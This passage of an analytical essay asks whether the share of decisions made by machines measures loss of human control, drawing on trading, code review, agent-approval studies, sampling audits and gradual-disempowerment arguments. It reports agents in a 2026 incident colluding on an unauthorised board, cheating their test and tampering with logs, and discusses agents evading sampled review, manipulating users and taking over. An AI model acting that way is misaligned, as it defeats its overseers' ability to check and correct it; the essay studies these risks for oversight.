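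An appeal also takes time. If a café's advertisement for its opening day disappears on Friday and returns on Tuesday, after the opening, the database may record a successful reversal even though no customers came.

### Articles on the web

In 2025, Graphite, a company that helps websites attract visitors from search engines, published a widely quoted estimate of machine writing, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. It took 65,000 English-language articles published from January 2020 to May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graphite counted an article as AI-written if a detection program made by the software company Surfer estimated that a language model had written more than half of it.

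The AI share of new articles rose quickly after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, passed 50% in November 2024, and then stayed close to that level until the end of the study. In separate research, Graphite estimated that AI articles made up only 14% of those in Google's search results.

Detectors make mistakes in both directions. Graphite tested Surfer's program on articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written, and it wrongly labelled 4.2% of them as AI. It missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had produced with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. If *m* is the measured AI share, and these error rates apply everywhere, the true share is

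(*m* − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042 − 0.006)

This lowers 50% only slightly, to 48%, but it lowers 14% to about 10%. The larger uncertainty is whether the error rates apply everywhere. A detector that recognises unedited text from GPT-4o may miss text from another model, or text that a person has revised. Some newspapers and other paid sites also block Common Crawl, so the archive probably contains too few human articles.

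The 50% threshold matters as well. Ahrefs, another company in the search business, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. The share of pages attributed to machines therefore depends heavily on how much AI text a page must contain to count.

People set the goals in web publishing too. Most mass-produced articles are published to attract visitors and earn advertising income. Google decides which pages those visitors see, and in 2024 it adopted a rule against publishing large numbers of unhelpful pages to influence search rankings, whether people or machines write them. A site owner can publish a million articles overnight, but they will reach few readers if Google leaves them out of its results. For the argument from throughput, this is the clearest case of machines producing about half of a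 field's output but getting far less than half of the attention.

However, the filter is also a machine, and a private company controls it. If Google changed its ranking, the 14% could become 40% even if nothing new were written, and readers could not appeal the change. Google also now places answers written by its own models above many of its results. A reader who stops at such an answer has read only machine text, even if people wrote all the articles below it.

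### Ratio, delay and rules compared

The next table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Machine share | Time for the harm to develop | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, May 2010 | Large | Minutes | The exchange's automatic pause |
| Individual shares, May 2010 | Large | Minutes | Returning buyers, and cancelled trades |
| Knight Capital | One program's orders | 45 minutes | Staff eventually stopped the orders |
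| Social media posts | Most decisions, by platforms' own reports | Hours to weeks | Appeals, for users who made them in time |
| Web articles | About half of new articles | Months | Search rankings |

The throughput ratio explains these results poorly. Seven of Knight's servers handled their orders correctly while the eighth was ruining the company, although the same program made the decisions on all eight. A bank can also lose control when machines don't make most of its decisions. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, a British bank, by hiding £827 million of losses in an account meant for small errors. That account resembled Knight's collecting account, except that Leeson filled his deliberately and by hand.

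Delay explains more of the difference in damage. Knight's staff were still working out the fault as the losses grew by about $10 million a minute. Wrongly removing posts does less damage partly because many of them are still worth restoring a week later. But delay doesn't explain why Knight's staff missed warnings that had reached them well before the market opened, when they still had enough time to act.

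An enforceable rule fits these cases best, provided it can take effect before the harm becomes permanent. Knight was subject to a rule that was good on paper, but it had no working mechanism to apply it. The CME's pause worked within seconds because the exchange had built it into the only place where E-minis trade. A much slower rule, such as the right to appeal a removal, is enough when people can undo the harm. How fast a rule must be depends on how long the harm takes to become permanent. The ratio of machine to human decisions matters mainly because it affects how much work is left for whoever applies the rule.

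These three fields show that people can keep control at a high ratio of machine to human decisions, at least for a while, but they can't prove that the ratio is irrelevant. The fields are also well known partly because they still function, so relying on them as examples would miss any industries that did not survive automation.

### Why these cases say little about general AI agents

Each field has a chokepoint. Orders must pass through an exchange, posts must pass through a platform, and most articles need a search engine to reach readers. Whoever runs the chokepoint can slow, block or reverse what passes through it, whatever the volume. But a general AI agent that writes software, sends e-mails, hires contractors and moves money has many ways to reach the same result, so blocking one may only lead it to use another.

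The rules for halting trading depend on simple measurements. An exchange can stop trading when an index future moves six points, because everyone agrees on what a price is. If an agent runs a company's purchasing, no single number shows whether it is still buying what the owners would want. A spending limit would catch a huge order for printers, but not a gradual shift toward a worse supplier.

Trading programs and classifiers also have fixed goals and, like a thermostat, don't resist correction. An agent that can plan might have hidden the e-mails or persuaded an engineer to leave it connected, but Knight's old function couldn't. China's trading halt failed because investors anticipated it and acted first. An agent that anticipates a rule could make it fail in the same way, even if the rule works on simpler programs.

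The cases do carry over where an agent needs permission to act. A bank can refuse a payment, and a company can withhold the password to its customer records, whether the request comes from a simple script or a very capable agent. How much that protects people depends on how many of the agent's important actions need permission, and on whether the agent could get it by deceiving the person in charge.

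## Human review when machine output grows

The most concrete link between throughput and loss of control is that people can't check everything machines produce. Many organisations depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

The *review rate* is the share of machine decisions that a person examines, before or after they take effect. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision can examine 960 in an eight-hour day. If a machine makes 100,000 decisions a day, her review rate is just under 1%, and examining them all would take 105 people.

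Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the general condition for proper review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the total reviewer time available. The throughput ratio doesn't appear in it, because output that nobody needs to check adds nothing to *V*.

Reviewers who run short of time may still review the same number of items by checking each one less carefully. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

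Hiring helps less than one might expect if the workload grows by a constant percentage. Suppose an office starts with twice the reviewer time it needs, and its workload grows by 30% a year. Without hiring, it falls behind after about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Adding reviewers equal to a tenth of its original staff each year delays this by only 1.3 years. Nobody has shown that workloads will grow this steadily, and Naito calls the condition itself an uncalibrated hypothesis. But sudden increases do happen. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

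A patent office can't stop strangers from applying, whereas a company that runs its own agents can slow them down. Naito therefore limits the argument to institutions that anyone can send work to, and proposes capping how much work they accept.

### Code review at one company

A company may choose not to slow its agents down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can check before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

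| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI program reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

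People reviewed more than before but covered a smaller share of the code. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

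These measures are weak evidence that the code was as good as before. Lenient reviewers can keep the merge rate high, and people revert only the faults they notice. He and colleagues point out that their data don't cover defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see different results.

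### What reviewers catch

A review rate counts every item that people look at, including those they approve without careful checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check a small amount of an agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

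Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, compared with 17% for beginners, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Both times include getting the agent to write the code, and the longer one also includes fixing the fault. Even so, they suggest that 30 seconds often allows only a glance. At 10.8 minutes an item, a reviewer would finish 44 items a day instead of 960.

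People reviewing an agent's requests catch fewer dangerous ones as the requests accumulate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests while working with the agent. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

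The share of errors that review catches is the share of items reviewed multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers notice in those items. The testers reviewed every command and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who checked a random fifth of the commands and noticed 80% of the dangerous ones in that sample would catch 16% of all dangerous commands, with far fewer interruptions.

Anthropic, which sells the agent, used this result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check as the default. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, they refused only six commands that the check allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

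Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of an agent's permission requests, most of which are probably harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People may review better when asked one question about the aim of the work than a hundred about its steps. Or plans may give them more to disagree with.

### From approving to interrupting

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person *in the loop*, who approves every decision, from a person *on the loop*, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews overall performance.

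Claude Code's users tend to move from the first role to the second. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.)

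Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but someone who has already approved each step has less reason to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise without anyone paying closer attention. The figures also don't show how many serious mistakes users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply technical information or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

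Two papers from August 2026 argue that human oversight will get worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. It adds that when one organisation's agents deal with another's, neither organisation can control the whole system. A company could review every message its purchasing agent sends and still not know how the supplier's agent reached its price. The paper offers a framework for thinking about such risks and doesn't measure how often they occur.

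Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Users get tired of approving requests and stop paying attention. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to recognise a mistake, because the agent does the work that kept those skills in practice. Mitchell and colleagues call for interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, and for employers to rotate reviewers before they tire.

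Their paper is also an argument, based on earlier research into automation. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the part about fatigue, but a one-session experiment can't show a lasting loss of skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with agents and how many faults they fixed, though a study of 36 people could easily miss such a link.

Alertness may also fade quickly. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an employer could keep reviewers alert by planting known errors among the items. The employer could also use the planted errors to measure what share of errors reviewers notice.

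### What a sample can show

People can still learn how well a machine is working when they review only a small share of its output. If the sample is random, the precision of an audit depends on the number of items reviewed and hardly at all on the number produced.

Suppose a reviewer picks *n* items at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which for large samples is about

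*p* = 3/*n*

If a sample of 3,000 items contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At 30 seconds per item, one person can check the sample in 25 hours, or about three working days. The sample is 3% of a day's output if the machine makes 100,000 decisions a day and 0.0003% if it makes a billion, but the precision is the same.

The formula assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*). Dissanayake and colleagues' participants noticed 39% of errors. At that rate, if reviewers find no errors in 3,000 items, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.26%. At the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, the limit is 0.74%. Doubling the time spent on each item may therefore lower the limit more than doubling the sample would, if it more than doubles the share of errors that reviewers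 notice.

Auditors who find a problem can fix its cause as well as the item in front of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results in aggregate and redesign or retrain it. A radiologist who corrects one report helps one patient, while a developer who notices that the program has become less accurate over several months can help every later patient. The developer can't help patients who have already had the wrong treatment.

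### What a sample misses

At a billion decisions a day, an error rate below 0.1% still allows almost a million errors. A bank that wrongly blocked that many payments each day could pass the audit and would still have to correct them all.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose one decision in ten million is catastrophic. A system that makes a billion decisions a day then causes a hundred catastrophes a day, but a daily sample of 3,000 would include one only about once in nine years. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in ten million, auditors would need about 30 million clean items, which would take one reviewer more than 31,000 working days. (The catastrophes would probably attract attention long before then, but only after they had happened.)

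If an agent can tell which of its actions someone will check, it may behave well only in those, so a sample could miss its errors. Choosing items at random after the agent has acted makes this harder, provided the agent can't alter the records. A sample of single items can also miss a plan that is harmful only as a whole. For example, an agent might copy a customer list one name at a time, and each copy would look like an ordinary query.

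A common remedy is to have people review the riskiest decisions and a sample of the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that overseeing every action is already difficult, and cites Microsoft's argument that humans should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. If the same share held for a machine that takes 100,000 actions a day, 800 of them would be irreversible. A reviewer who can look at 960 items a day could check all 800, plus 160 chosen at random from the rest, while still reviewing less than 1% of the machine's actions.

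This works only if something sorts the actions correctly. Anthropic's figure comes from its own model, Claude, which judged each action without seeing the whole task. If the sorting program missed one irreversible action in ten, 80 a day would go into the group that the reviewer barely samples. The number of actions also matters. At a billion a day, 0.8% is eight million, enough to occupy more than 8,300 reviewers.

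Some systems need far more review than this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed it for 29.6%. One possible reason is that the second system was better at indicating which answers were doubtful. At 100,000 cases a day, reviewing even the lower share would take about 31 people at 30 seconds a case.

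### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

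Greenblatt (2026), summarising the *Brief independent investigation*, adds that the agents found a way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

The volume doesn't explain why nobody stepped in. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 items would take one person 73 working days to read, so about ten people could have read the whole board over the seven days from 7 to 13 July. They wouldn't have needed to read it all, because the board's existence was itself a sign of trouble and one message could have revealed it.

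Someone would first have had to find the board among everything else that 1,200 agents were producing. Sampling could have helped here too. If only one item in a thousand had involved the board, a random sample of 3,000 items would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With a program that raised an alarm whenever supposedly separate agents made contact, no one would have had to read anything until the alarm went off.

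Missing or unattended monitoring is therefore a better explanation than volume, but the arithmetic isn't enough to determine whether the monitoring was missing or unattended. That would require knowing which monitors were running, what they reported and whether anyone was reading the reports. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active. At Knight Capital, one person could have read all 97 of the unheeded warning e-mails in under an hour, so volume wasn't the problem there either.

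### When less review means less control

How much a falling review rate matters depends mainly on the consequences of the errors that nobody checks. Suppose people review 1% of a system's 100,000 daily decisions and the error rate is 0.1%. About 99 errors then get through each day. A music service can leave that many bad recommendations uncorrected because listeners can skip songs they dislike, but a hospital can't accept even one day in which 99 patients lose their only medical records.

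| Unreviewed decision | Stakes | Can people undo it? | Review that may be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a song | Low | Yes, by skipping it | Listeners' complaints |
| Changing the layout of a web page | Usually low | Yes, by restoring the old version | Automatic tests and a sample |
| Closing a trader's online shop | High | Only if the shop reopens before it fails | An appeal that is fast enough |
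| Sending a confidential file to a stranger | High | No | A check before sending |

In the first two rows, a low review rate is ordinary delegation. The people in charge can use complaints and samples to see how the system is doing and change it before the harm becomes permanent, which a slow principal must be able to do to stay in control. In the last row, they can learn from a sample taken afterwards only how many secrets they have lost. If no person or reliable system checks such decisions in advance, people have lost control of them, even if there are only five a day.

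The software company in He and colleagues' study can usually undo a bad change to its code, so the drop in human review from 89% to 68% is mostly delegation. But a change that exposes customers' passwords does permanent harm within minutes, and the company's overall review rate doesn't show whether people still check changes of that kind. The company measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which didn't show the fall in review, so managers who watched only that number would have made the company less careful without deciding to.

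In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, it matters whether the company could return to its old review rate. In April 2026 it could still have done so by merging fewer changes or hiring more reviewers, though it would have lost some of the output it had gained.

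## Delegation that cannot be taken back

A company that lets AI programs review its code can go back to human review as long as it still employs people who understand the code. If those people leave and nobody replaces them, the company loses that option, even though the machines' share of the decisions hasn't changed. The share version of the argument is much more convincing when based on this kind of dependence than on counts. Its claim is then that people who hand over most of their decisions will lose the means to take them back.

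Sienicki and Sienicki measure people's influence at a given time separately from their chance of keeping or regaining it. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the operation, but will almost certainly wake up and can then change doctors. Someone who has signed a binding contract to hand over a house next month still decides what happens in it today. A throughput ratio describes only the present, so it would make the patient look worse off than the homeowner.

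### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* begins with cars. Letting a person drive may soon be a disadvantage, and few people will do it. The same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
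3. AI systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody gave them, because they will be good enough at deciding to manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if AI systems are only cheaper or faster than people, rather than better at thinking. For example, an insurer might start delegating small claims to a program that settles them slightly worse than its staff would, because the program costs a hundredth as much.

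People will still want to make some decisions themselves for reasons other than competence. Parents choose their baby's name, and a verdict carries weight partly because twelve citizens reached it. Decisions like these could be a tiny share of all decisions and still include who governs a country. But competence often matters most when the stakes are high. Someone who puts up with a mediocre receptionist may travel a long way for a better surgeon, so people may feel the most pressure to hand over the most important decisions.

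The claim that AI systems could take over decisions nobody gave them is about deception. AI Impacts quotes Richard Ngo, who imagines AI assistants that give users biased information and manipulate them emotionally until the assistants effectively control large organisations. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who compares people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He has to hire someone to run it, but he can't tell from interviews and references which applicants care about his interests and which only pretend to. The child makes the most important decision, whom to hire, himself. He loses control because he can't judge the applicants, and he would still lose it if the person he hired made only ten decisions a year.

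The second premise of the argument from throughput is that making most decisions leads to controlling the future. AI Impacts supports this premise by quoting the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014) that it becomes "increasingly difficult for humans to directly control what happens" once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines.

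Christiano's argument starts from goals rather than the number of decisions. At present, very little besides people pushes the future towards a goal, since forces such as earthquakes and asteroids shape it without aiming at anything. Even a company such as PepsiCo, which may seem to have its own aims, consists of people who are legally bound to act in other people's interests. If machines ran such companies, the companies might become less tied to those interests, and a large part of the world's resources could go towards aims that no person cares about.

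Christiano used numbers to explain why people couldn't keep managing the machines. He asked readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. With 7 trillion workers, even if everyone on earth helped, each person would have 1,000 to manage and could give each one 29 seconds of attention in an eight-hour day. With 70 trillion, that would fall to 3 seconds.

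Large companies deal with this by having managers manage other managers. If each manager directs ten others, one person can reach 1,000 workers through three levels and 10,000 through four. If 95% of what the person wants survives each level, about 86% reaches the workers through three levels and 81% through four. If only 70% survives, the figures are 34% and 24%. Multiplying the number of workers by ten therefore does much less damage than having unreliable managers.

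Christiano also had a reason that doesn't depend on numbers. He expected machines to plan and decide better than people by a widening margin, so AI systems left to themselves would outperform those that people managed closely. Close management would then be a handicap even for someone with time for it. He called this the most speculative part of his essay, and thought coordination, such as regulation, was more likely to prevent this outcome than to prevent the faster growth and falling wages he also predicted.

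Whether losing control would lead to a bad future is a separate question. Christiano accepted that machines might serve human interests, share human values or have other worthwhile values. People could then live well without being in control.

One counterargument from AI Impacts is that owning vastly superior software doesn't generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. A driver whose navigation program compares thousands of routes still chooses her destination.

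But the counterargument covers only a favourable case, in which the driver owns the program or can easily change it, can tell whether she has arrived, and could find her way by road signs if she had to. The counterargument doesn't cover a job applicant rejected by a company's software, because the software isn't doing what he wants. Nor does it cover a driver who can no longer find her way without the program, in a country that has taken down its road signs.

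### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this worry about dependence to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. People easily overlook that need because no society has ever been without it.

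In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers' pay. A nurse can buy coffee because a hospital needs her work and a café wants her money. If AI replaces her and most other workers, their wages stop, and businesses have less reason to produce what those workers want.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If AI did the policing, there would be no human officers to refuse the order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

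In culture, the need for human followers has limited how much harm an idea can do. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves.

Each step towards this outcome can be sensible. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment may lose to a faster rival. A student who expects AI to take over a job trains for something else, which leaves fewer people able to do the job and gives firms another reason to automate it. A government can tax AI companies to support the workers they replaced, but those workers then depend on a government that no longer needs them.

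On this argument, people could lose their bargaining power even if every AI system followed its instructions. The machines don't have to act together, as they do in the standard form of the argument from throughput.

Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on historical comparisons for evidence, and the comparison with oil gives mixed results. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, though it was one before the oil and its citizens still pay high taxes. Institutions can evidently survive a change in where a state's money comes from, at least for some decades. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and police, so the example can't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

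In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. He thinks ordinary people have influence mainly because they could rebel or stop working. In his view, a government that taxed people as much as before might still ignore them once it no longer needed their work.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not convinced by the paper. Mowshowitz reads him as assuming that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them, and replies that many owners will let their systems run themselves, because owners who insist on making the decisions will lose to those who don't. Owners can also lose power without immediately losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.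 If a hundred people owned and perfectly controlled every AI system, humans would still be in control, but nearly everyone would have no say.

### What a throughput ratio could track

Kulveit and colleagues' argument involves quantities of work only where it concerns machines replacing human labour. A throughput ratio could measure that replacement, but only poorly, because the ratio also rises when machines do work that nobody did before.

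Suppose a translation bureau's 20 translators together produce 40,000 words a day. If the bureau adds a machine that produces 960,000 words of rough translation a day for customers who would never have paid a person, the ratio of machine to human throughput is 24, and the bureau still needs all its translators. If it instead dismisses 19 of them and gives their work to the machine, the machine produces 38,000 words a day and the remaining translator 2,000. The ratio is only 19, but the translators have lost nearly all their bargaining power.

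Even a machine share that measures true replacement can mislead, because workers keep their leverage when the machines can't run without them, whatever share of the work they do. Suppose a port replaces 900 of its 1,000 dockers with machines, which then move 90% of the cargo. A strike by the remaining 100 would stop 10% of the cargo if they load their own ships by hand, but all of it if they control the cranes that every container passes through.

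Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that resemble throughput shares, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates. The words "major", "without supervision" and "widely consumed" exclude most of what a raw count would include. Collecting these figures would take much more work than counting tokens, since someone would have to judge which decisions were major and who had really made them. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

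### Coalitions and control of the agenda

RAND, an American research institute, has tried to make the loss of influence measurable. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

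On a five-person planning board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux's model has three ways AI could reduce people's influence over a group like this.

Human disenfranchisement occurs when fewer people take part in decisions. If software takes over much of a town board's work and the town cuts the board from five seats to three, any two members can decide. People still cast every vote, but the townspeople have fewer representatives, and a developer who wants to buy a majority needs to bribe only two members instead of three.

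Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members. If the town keeps its five people and adds four AI members, a majority takes five votes. Only one of the 126 minimal coalitions consists entirely of people, so the people can decide without the AI members only if all five agree. If the AI members vote alike, as copies of one model may, they can have most of the power with 44% of the votes, because they need just one person on their side to win.

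The last is agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but determines which options people see. A manager might choose freely among five job applicants after a program has removed 195 others. Choosing one of 200 equally likely applicants takes 7.6 bits. The program supplies 5.3 of these by drawing up the shortlist, and the manager supplies the other 2.3. If the program picks four unsuitable people and one good one, the manager has little real choice, although company records would show that a person made every appointment.

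Control of the agenda can be much more powerful when a group votes repeatedly. Suppose three councillors divide a $100 million budget among their districts. An AI assistant drafts each proposal, and the council either accepts it or keeps the current plan. The assistant is biased towards contracts for the company that made it. Each councillor votes for whichever option gives their own district more money.

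| Plan, in millions of dollars | North | East | South | Assistant's maker | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 | |
| Proposal 1 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 | North and East |
| Proposal 2 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 64 | North and South |
| Proposal 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | East and South |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one. People cast every vote, yet after three proposals the company has 97% of the money and all three districts are worse off than at the start.

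These councillors are short-sighted, but foresight might not protect them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a similar procedure in which everyone knows everyone else's preferences and the agenda setter has no vote. They find that the setter can still get dictatorial power if the voters' preferences are what they call manipulable. The voters foresee the outcome, but they can't commit to rejecting later proposals that would benefit a majority of them at the time.

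The assistant's power comes from being the only one allowed to make proposals. If any councillor could propose going back to the starting plan after the third vote, the proposal would pass unanimously. People can therefore protect themselves by keeping the right to add options, provided they know which options are missing. This is harder to know when the assistant also does the research. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux warns that agenda control would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had left out.

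A count of final decisions would miss all of this, because the machine share of the council's final decisions is zero both before the first vote and after the last. Moon and Boudreaux suggest policymakers consider requiring people in every decisive coalition in high-stakes fields. Officials applying that rule would also miss the change if they looked only at who votes. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing for AI influence over the available options as well.

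The formal end state of their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. If that coalition contains only AI systems, people no longer have a say. But a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, and so does a dictatorship, where the coalition is one person. We therefore learn little from the number of coalitions unless we also know who is in them.

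Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many organisations at once would be costly and complicated. Only the first requires the AI to resist. A town could be stuck with obedient software because nobody remembers how to run the waterworks without it. The mathematics identifies the end state but gives no estimate of how close any government or company is to it.

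### Keeping control by supervising

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that people will lose control as machines do more of the work. They expect people's jobs to shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. Their use of "normal" allows for large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

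Narayanan and Kapoor think people have many options between approving every action and trusting AI completely. A company can monitor its systems, audit them, give them only the permissions a task requires, and install automatic cut-offs. They also think companies have a commercial reason to do this, since an AI system that nobody can control makes too many costly mistakes. Because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, they think people will have time to learn how to supervise it.

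Radiology gives them some support. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. An organisation can therefore use a lot of AI and still need more experts, but we can't tell from this example how often those experts overrule the AI, or whether they could do without it. Demand for scans may also have grown, and the AI models were probably much narrower than the systems that worry Christiano.

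*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Gradual change does not guarantee that people will keep control, either. It gives them time to react, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual change that people might not want to stop at any stage.

Another reply, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee company heads leaving most or all big decisions to AI. Its author asks whether technology that could do this would still be normal. How much control a company head keeps depends on whether she can still reject the AI's advice. She might see that it would close a factory she wants to keep, and refuse. But if she understands too little to disagree and her board would dismiss her for ignoring the advice, she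 has little control even though she keeps her title.

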